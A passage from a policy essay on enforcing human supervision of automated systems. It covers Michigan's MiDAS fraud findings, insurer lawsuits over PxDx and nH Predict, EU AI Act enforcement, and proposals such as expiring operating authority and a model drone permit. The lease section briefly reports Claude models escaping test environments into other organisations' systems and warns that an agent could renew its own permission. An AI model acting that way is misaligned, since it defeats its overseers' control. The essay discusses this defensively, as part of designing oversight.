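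Uber itself was penalized, but for failing to explain its decisions. It could have avoided the penalty by sending the drivers a proper explanation, without changing how its staff reviewed closures.

### Michigan removes the human

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a system called MiDAS decide, without even a nominal human reviewer, whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The state seized paychecks and tax refunds without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that automatically imposing large penalties had made matters worse, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

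Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people in less than two years and had an error rate of 93%, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Sources differ on which cases the 93% covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, whereas InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no human had reviewed. The second version seems more likely, since 93% of 50,000 is 46,500, more than the number of people reported as wrongly accused. A later state review reportedly found that 44% of the findings with some human involvement were also wrong. Those cases may have differed in kind from the fully automated ones, but the figure suggests that restoring human review would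 not have been enough by itself.

The state then reached two settlements. The first, in 2017, resolved a federal lawsuit brought by a union, a legal centre and several individuals. A lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to have fraud findings reversed, many with refunds. The disputed findings end in August 2015, so the state had apparently changed its procedure before settling.

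The second lawsuit sought compensation. The state argued that it owed nothing, but lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022). It then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than eight years after the claimants sued.

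The state agreed to refund qualifying claimants more than it had falsely said they owed. But claimants qualified only if the state had taken their money on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The cutoff apparently reflects a six-month deadline for notifying the state of a claim. People who lost money earlier could get nothing from this settlement, although the system had treated them the same way.

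Michigan's claimants had better evidence than most because the state had reviewed its own findings and counted the errors. Without that review, a claimant who could prove that the system was wrong about her could hardly have shown that it was wrong about tens of thousands of others.

### Doctors who push the button

Three large American health insurers face class actions claiming that software made decisions that doctors should have made. All three deny it, and no court has yet decided whether it happened.

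The case against Cigna concerns a process called PxDx, which compares a claim with preset criteria. The patients allege that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If that is accurate, the reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with 15,000 hours if each had taken three minutes.

Cigna's policies said that "a Medical Director" would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that Cigna could not reasonably read the policy as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations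 were true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

Several patients still lost claims because of what they knew, or could prove, about the software. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter about the software. Three patients, including the one the case is named after, had no such letter and no evidence to contradict her, so they could not pursue the claims about PxDx. Another patient had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, but said he understood what it meant only after reading an article by the news organisation ProPublica in 2023. Two of his claims were too late, but his claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the health plan survived because its deadline depended on what he actually knew.

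Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the patients had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. If they win, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims, which would be closer to enforcing supervision than anything in the European or Michigan cases.

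The other two suits concern nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care patients will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and other patients say the program overrode doctors.

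Federal law blocked several of their claims, but the claim for breach of contract survived. The insurer's own coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) explains. That order, from March 2026, also specifies what the insurer has to produce. The list includes:

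- documents on whether it designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions;
- the savings it expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth, the company behind the program;
- evaluations, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last;
- the work and membership of its internal AI Review Board.

The insurer can withhold the source code, but the staff records are probably more valuable here because they can show whether anyone was free to disagree with the program. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave employees little room to use their own judgment.

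The complaint about nH Predict alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People often call the 90% figure an "error rate", which is misleading because the patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. The reversals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, but they do suggest that a careful reviewer would have found some errors before the patients did.

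A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that doctors decide what is medically necessary and that the tool helps guide recovery planning (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Humana, which also used nH Predict, says in its part of the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that its medical directors made every denial individually.

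Neither case is near a verdict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the UnitedHealth patients until 31 December 2026 to seek class status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may have moved, because in September the court asked both sides to propose changes to the schedule. The court also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add the filed-rate defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The patients had opposed the amendment in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana Inc* (2026) gave the Humana patients until 15 October to seek class status, with written arguments continuing until April 2027.

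### Who could sue, and what they could show

| Case | Who acted | Evidence about the human step | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | A refused loan applicant | Refusals nearly always followed low scores | Its scoring needs a legal exception |
| Uber | Drivers who lost their accounts | Uber's own review procedure | Must explain decisions; €584,000 for failing to |
| Michigan | Accused claimants, a union and a legal centre | The state's review of its own findings | Reversals, refunds and $20 million |
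| Cigna | Patients with letters mentioning PxDx | Policy wording and the alleged 1.2 seconds | None yet |
| UnitedHealth and Humana | Patients and families | Coverage documents and, for UnitedHealth, staff targets | None yet |

Every claimant in the table had lost something specific, such as a loan, a job or medical care. Someone whose claim an insurer approved after a one-second review would have nothing to sue over, even though the review was just as nominal. If a railway drone flies for a month with nobody watching and doesn't hit anything, there is probably no claimant. Private lawsuits can therefore punish some of the harm from poor supervision, but they are badly suited to punishing poor supervision that harms no one.

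The organisations also controlled most of the evidence. Whether patients could sue over PxDx depended on Cigna's letters, and the UnitedHealth patients needed a court order to find out how the company rewarded its staff. Claimants who reached a judge have often done well with little evidence, but most people never learn enough to bring a claim.

Another weakness of the American insurance cases is that they rest largely on what the insurers chose to promise. An insurer worried about Cigna's experience could instruct its doctors to read the files, or it could delete the words "Medical Director" from next year's policy. Rewording a policy would not get around a statute, and the Cigna patients also rely on a California law that reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed health professionals.

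### Who can act under the AI Act

Regulators can enforce the EU's AI Act whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents and logs, inspect without warning, and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. For banks, the authority is normally the existing financial regulator. An authority could act against a deployer that had no competent overseer even if the system had never made a mistake, much as the nuclear regulator shut Peach Bottom without waiting for an accident.

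An authority can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Providers face the same maximum if they build a system that does not meet Article 14. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Public bodies may escape fines, because the Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine government agencies. An agency that repeated Michigan's mistake, or an emergency call centre that left its night shift unstaffed, might have to correct the problem but pay no fine.

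The Act gives individuals fewer powers than it gives the authorities. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they haven't been harmed, but the Act does not entitle them to a particular outcome, such as the authority imposing a fine. It also gives people no right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. A person who loses money has to rely on the GDPR or national law. Approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers.

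The Act gives people the right to have a deployer explain what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a company can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. With this right, Uber's drivers would not have needed to prove that the human reviews were symbolic before asking what the software did.

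No authority has fined anyone for breaching the high-risk oversight duties, because those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The lack of fines therefore does not show whether deployers supervise their systems well or how strict the authorities will be. The first cases will probably take some time to appear even after that date, since most systems already in use will be exempt until someone significantly redesigns them.

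## What would make the requirement enforceable?

The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply for at least another year, so legislators, regulators and buyers still have time to write enforceable requirements. The seven changes in the table would help most. Together they address five of the six routes to a lapse, all except a planned phase-out of human review, which can be sensible if somebody has to approve each stage.

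| Change | Lapse it prevents or exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the duty to a permanent post | The named supervisor leaves | Reserve staff |
| Make the successor accept the watch | A missed relief | Overlapping shifts |
| Let the system's authority expire | A vacancy that nobody notices | Unwanted stops |
| Cap the systems per supervisor | A growing workload | Wages |
| Require outside inspection | Lapses that the deployer's records hide | Fees, inspectors and some secrecy |
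| Penalise the organisation and protect supervisors | Vacancies and nominal review that save money | Fines and some needless stops |
| Put the requirement in statute | A quiet change of policy | Slower improvement |

### A post that somebody always fills

A rule can require the deployer to have a qualified supervisor on watch whenever the system operates, without naming a particular person. If a supervisor resigns, the deployer then keeps both its permission to operate and its duty to supervise, as with reactor licences.

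The cost of human supervision depends on how many hours the system runs. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. If each costs €60,000 a year, the post costs €300,000. That is a lot for a tool that ranks CVs, but its owner can reduce the cost by switching it off at night.

The best argument for naming a person is that sharing a post weakens responsibility. Five people who take turns may each assume that another has dealt with a recurring alarm. The deployer can avoid this by logging who is supervising at every moment, while the duty stays with the organisation. Some draft laws don't settle whether the duty attaches to a person or a post. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a "designated human commander" to keep ultimate authority over force involving AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous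 weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. If that means a post in the chain of command, the duty passes to the next officer, but if it means a named officer, a reassignment could leave the weapon without a designated commander.

A supervisor's watch should end only when her successor accepts it, as on a ship. If each handover keeps both supervisors at the console for ten minutes, three a day add about 180 paid hours a year. But if the night supervisor never arrives, the day supervisor might still be at her desk after sixteen hours, complying with the rule but noticing very little. She should therefore also be allowed to leave once she has put the system into its safe state. The deployer then loses output when relief doesn't arrive, which gives it a reason to find a replacement.

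### Authority that runs out

Both rules still depend on people following them. A system whose authority expires stops even if everybody has forgotten about it. Engineers call a temporary permission of this kind a lease, and it could work like this:

1. A server that the AI system cannot control issues a permission lasting 30 minutes.
2. The payment gateway, or whatever else carries out the system's actions, checks the permission before each one.
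3. The supervisor on watch renews it. The server accepts renewals only from people whose training is up to date.
4. If nobody renews it, the gateway refuses further actions and the system enters its safe state.

If a system's permission to act runs out after half an hour unless a supervisor renews it, the system would run unwatched for at most half an hour, even if the supervisor's post stays empty for three weeks. That is still too long for some systems. An agent that sends 1,000 payments an hour could send 500 in that time, so its permission should also run out after a set number of payments, such as 50.

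The server that renews an agent's permission has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can renew its own permission can continue without its supervisor's approval. This concern is practical, since Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

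Deployers will dislike the false stops. A system that runs all day needs 48 renewals a day, or 17,520 a year. If supervisors forget one in a thousand, the system stops unnecessarily about 17 times a year. Expiry, like a ship's bridge alarm, can detect an absent supervisor but not an inattentive one, so the deployer still needs seeded tests.

### When stopping is dangerous

The hardest objection to expiring authority is that some systems have no safe state. Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A ship whose defences shut down during an attack may sink. A rule that stops these systems when the supervisor disappears could kill the people it is supposed to protect. It would also let an enemy disarm the ship by jamming the supervisor's link or killing the supervisor.

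This is a good reason not to stop a system immediately, but a weaker reason not to limit how long it can run unsupervised. Suppose an AI system adjusts a patient's ventilator and, when unsupervised, makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours on average. If the nurse is away for 20 minutes, the chance of such an error is about 1 in 30,000, so the system should keep running. If the post stays empty for three weeks, the chance is about 5%. The hospital needs the first 20 minutes to bring in someone else, but it can't justify leaving the post empty for three weeks.

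Rules can also address much of the problem before the system starts. Even if a system cannot stop safely, it can often safely stop accepting new work. Rules could forbid an operator to launch an uncrewed cargo aircraft unless it has supervisors for the whole flight and a reserve, or forbid a hospital to connect new patients unless a nurse can take over by hand.

If a running system loses its supervisor, it can give up part of its authority instead of all of it. The ventilator could hold the last settings that a clinician approved and sound an alarm on the next ward. The aircraft could stop choosing its own route and land at a planned airfield. Deployers have to test such fallbacks under the faults likely to accompany the loss of a supervisor. The drone that crashed near Nogales had a fallback, but it depended on an engine that had already stopped.

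The ship is a harder case. If its officers are dead or cut off, the system could keep firing at incoming missiles within the area and hours the commander had authorised. It might then hit a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot batteries did, with nobody able to stop it. But if it stopped firing, the crew might die. The objection succeeds here, and a law should allow the system to continue. The exception should specify the targets, area and number of hours, because a word like "appropriate" would cover far more than this emergency.

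Very fast weapons do not need a wider exception. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, on a space-based interceptor that might hit a missile within 90 seconds of the missile's launch. Nobody could approve that shot in time, but a crew could renew the interceptor's authority to fire every few hours, before any launch.

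Exceptions also invite abuse, because a deployer who finds stops inconvenient can claim that its system has no safe state. The law should require anyone who makes that claim to prove it to the regulator before deployment, and then to keep reserve supervisors on duty and maintain a second control site. The expense would leave little to gain for a company that only wants to save on staff.

By contrast, US Senate bill S.4682 would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision and intervention only "when appropriate given system design", and all the listed requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could design a weapon that nobody can supervise and then argue that supervision isn't appropriate for it. The bill's fail-safe is manual control when the autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed, which doesn't help if no operator is available.

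### Fewer systems per person

An operator with 60 drones needs 15 pilots on each shift if each may watch four drones, but only five if each may watch twelve. A cap on drones per pilot removes the temptation to save the salaries of the other ten.

Critics can fairly say that any cap is arbitrary and will soon be out of date. Next year's drones may need less attention, and a low cap would then add to the cost of railway inspections without making them safer. A regulator could base the cap on tests of how many planted faults pilots catch as their workload rises. If they catch 95% with four drones, 91% with six and 78% with eight, and the standard is 90%, the cap is six. An operator who improves the display could apply for another test. For software agents, the cap should also cover alerts or decisions per hour, because one agent can start many copies of itself.

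### Inspectors and auditors

Outside checks are spreading quickly, but they mostly apply to the companies that develop AI models. The most demanding American law is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. Illinois is the third state to regulate large developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with rules in California, New York and the EU, which generally rely on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results.

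The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits begin a year later and apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

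The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It sets out four layers of checking: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

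CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic has separately committed to accept embedded outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match this. Embedded evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but they would be there at the companies' invitation, which the companies could presumably withdraw.

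All these measures concern developers and their models, not the supervision of each deployment. An evaluator who spent a year inside Anthropic would not learn whether a hospital using Claude had anyone supervising it on a given night.

The main difficulty with inspecting deployments is their number. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes five people, so 1,000 deployments would need 5,000. A regulator could afford that only for the few systems that might kill many people. For the rest, it could make surprise visits to a random sample and write the errors planted in deployers' seeded tests, both of which are much cheaper.

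Governments have been reluctant to accept similar checks on themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Fines, and protection for the person who stops the system

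Suppose that a deployer saves €100,000 a year by leaving the night post empty, that inspectors visit one deployer in twenty each year, and that a visit always exposes the vacancy. The fine then has to exceed €2 million for breaking the rule to cost the deployer more, on average, than it saves. If inspectors visit one deployer in ten, the fine has to exceed only €1 million.

The organisation should pay any fine, because it decides how many supervisors to hire and how much work to give them. But heavy fines can encourage concealment: a manager facing a €2 million penalty for one night's lapse may alter the roster. The regulator can reduce that incentive by fining deployers far less for lapses they report promptly and far more for false logs. Individuals should answer for falsifying records or walking away from the console, but not for failing to keep up with an impossible workload.

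Supervisors also need protection when they stop a system, because stopping it costs the employer money immediately, and the employer may never learn that it prevented an accident. The Illinois act creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The HALO Act would do something similar for military personnel. But a supervisor may have to stop the system first and explain later, so the law should also protect her for stopping it, even if she turns out to have been wrong.

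Some supervisors with this protection will stop the system whenever they feel nervous, and the employer should be free to retrain or move anyone who does so repeatedly without a reason. But the employer should have to show a pattern, because if a supervisor can lose her job over one mistaken stop, her colleagues will learn not to use the button.

### A promise to pay if the human fails

Customers could penalise poor supervision through contracts instead of waiting for a regulator. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models what might prevent this. Suppose a company sells AI readings of medical scans and says its radiologists can step in when the AI fails. The hospital can't tell whether they still can, because a good reading looks the same either way. The company could make its claim credible by pledging a large payment for each proven failure. If its radiologists catch most failures,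 it will rarely have to pay, whereas a company that has let their skills decay would pay much more often and so be reluctant to make the same pledge.

The pledge has to exceed the hospital's loss because the hospital cannot prove every failure. In the model, the chance of proving one is θ₀(1 − s), where θ₀ is the basic chance of proof and s measures how much the AI and its checker make the same errors because they use the same underlying model. For radiology, Bauer sets θ₀ at 0.78. If s is 0.4, the chance is 0.78 × 0.6, or about 47%. To recover a loss of €100,000 on average, the hospital needs a pledge of about €214,000. If courts enforce the pledge only up to the actual loss, the hospital recovers about €47,000 on average.

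English courts can enforce a payment above the actual loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and keeping human experts capable might count as such an interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise this interest only where pledges of such payments can already distinguish good providers from bad ones. Under that assumption, companies' expectations are self-fulfilling. The pledges work, and give courts an interest to protect, if companies expect courts to enforce large ones, but they fail if companies expect courts to enforce only the actual loss. In the English version of the model, the threshold between these outcomes is an expected enforceable payment of 1.77 times the loss.

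A pledge is also worthless if the company can't pay it, and companies may need insurance to do so. In January 2026, insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover. In the model, if such exclusions leave companies able to pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, the expectation that courts will enforce large pledges collapses and does not recover when the cover returns. It does recover if the cover returns after one period.

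Bauer acknowledges that much of this is assumed. No known court has ruled on whether human capability behind an AI product is a legitimate interest, and a single ruling that it isn't would invalidate the model for that country. Bauer chose the numbers to fit legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from data on contracts. The English ceiling of four times the loss comes from litigation over one default interest rate, and other plausible choices move the tipping point between about 1.6 and 2.2. A computer check of part of the mathematics confirms only that some of the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Bauer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he runs a compliance advisory firm and has published a practitioner's book based on this work.

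The model is best read as an explanation of how such a trap could arise. Its most useful suggestion, which works even if the model is wrong, is that the parties can make the payment part of the price instead of damages for a breach. The hospital might pay €10,000 in months when the radiologists pass a seeded test and €2,000 in months when they don't. Under English law, the rule against penalties covers only payments for breaking a contract, although a court might apply it to a price term that was really a disguised penalty. Bauer calculates that when the parties have this option, the trap can cost them no more than drafting the alternative would.

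### Requiring a public vote

Changing a statute takes a public vote, while a department can change its policy without one. A public vote doesn't guarantee a strict rule, and EU legislators postponed the AI Act's oversight duties in July 2026. But they did so in a published law, so anyone could read the new dates and object.

The Pentagon objects that statutes change too slowly. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Michael said the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and predicted that such policies would change more often than in the past. The department had asked to raise funding for its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. A limit that Congress wrote for current drones could be badly wrong for later models.

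Much of this difficulty goes away if the statute contains the lasting parts of the requirement and leaves the numbers to published regulations. Congress can require that somebody always be on watch, that the operator answer for any gap in the watch and that the weapon have a fallback, without deciding whether a crew may control four drones or six. A bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would sort autonomous weapons and AI tools by the level of human judgment they need, and regulations could then set a staffing ratio for each category.

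Statutory wording can still let a department loosen the rules. The Senate committee's draft would require weapons to comply with several bodies of law and with "Department of Defense policy", the Arms Control Association reports. The department could change that last requirement by changing its policy. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is firmer because it would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to put safeguards into this year's defence bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass that bill before it expires in January, the next one will start with the president's budget request, due in early February 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig.

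### A model clause

This clause puts the seven changes into a permit for the railway drones. The numbers are only examples.

> The operator shall keep a qualified supervisor on watch whenever a drone is flying, regardless of staff changes. No one may watch more than four drones at once. The watch passes when the outgoing and incoming supervisors both sign the log at the console. A supervisor without a successor shall land the drones before leaving. Anyone who finds the post empty shall sign on alone, and the log shall send the regulator a record of the gap. A drone may fly only if the supervisor on watch has renewed its authority to fly within the last 30 minutes. Software may not renew this authority. When it expires, the drone shall land at the nearest approved site. The regulator may inspect without notice and introduce test faults. The operator shall pay €10,000 for each hour, or part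 of an hour, of unsupervised flight. After three gaps in a year, the operator shall stop flying drones until the regulator is satisfied. The operator shall not punish anyone for landing a drone in good faith. The regulator may tighten these terms at any time, but may raise the limit of four drones only after publishing test results that support the change. Only the legislature may loosen any other term.

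Suppose the operator reassigns its only night pilot to a training job and doesn't replace him. The permit remains valid, because it never depended on him. At five o'clock the day pilot has nobody to hand over to, so she lands the drones and goes home. The railway isn't inspected that night, and the operator's managers hear about it in the morning. If she leaves the drones flying instead, they land within half an hour.

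A missed relief is harder to deal with. The day pilot renews the authority at 4:55 and leaves at five, and the night pilot arrives at 5:20. The authority lasts until 5:25, so the drones fly unwatched for twenty minutes without landing. The night pilot can't get the day pilot's signature, so he has to sign on alone, and the log shows the gap. The operator owes €10,000. But if the day pilot has lent him her login, the log shows a normal handover, and an inspector would need the door records to find out what happened.

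If a drone operator rewrites its safety manual to let each pilot watch eight drones, the lower limit in its permit still applies, because the permit sets its own limit and doesn't refer to the manual. The operator can ask the regulator for a higher limit, but the regulator must publish test results before granting one. A new government that wants to allow flights with no supervisor needs a legislative vote, provided that the statute behind the permit prevents the regulator from waiving the duty. A contract can require both parties' written consent to any looser term.
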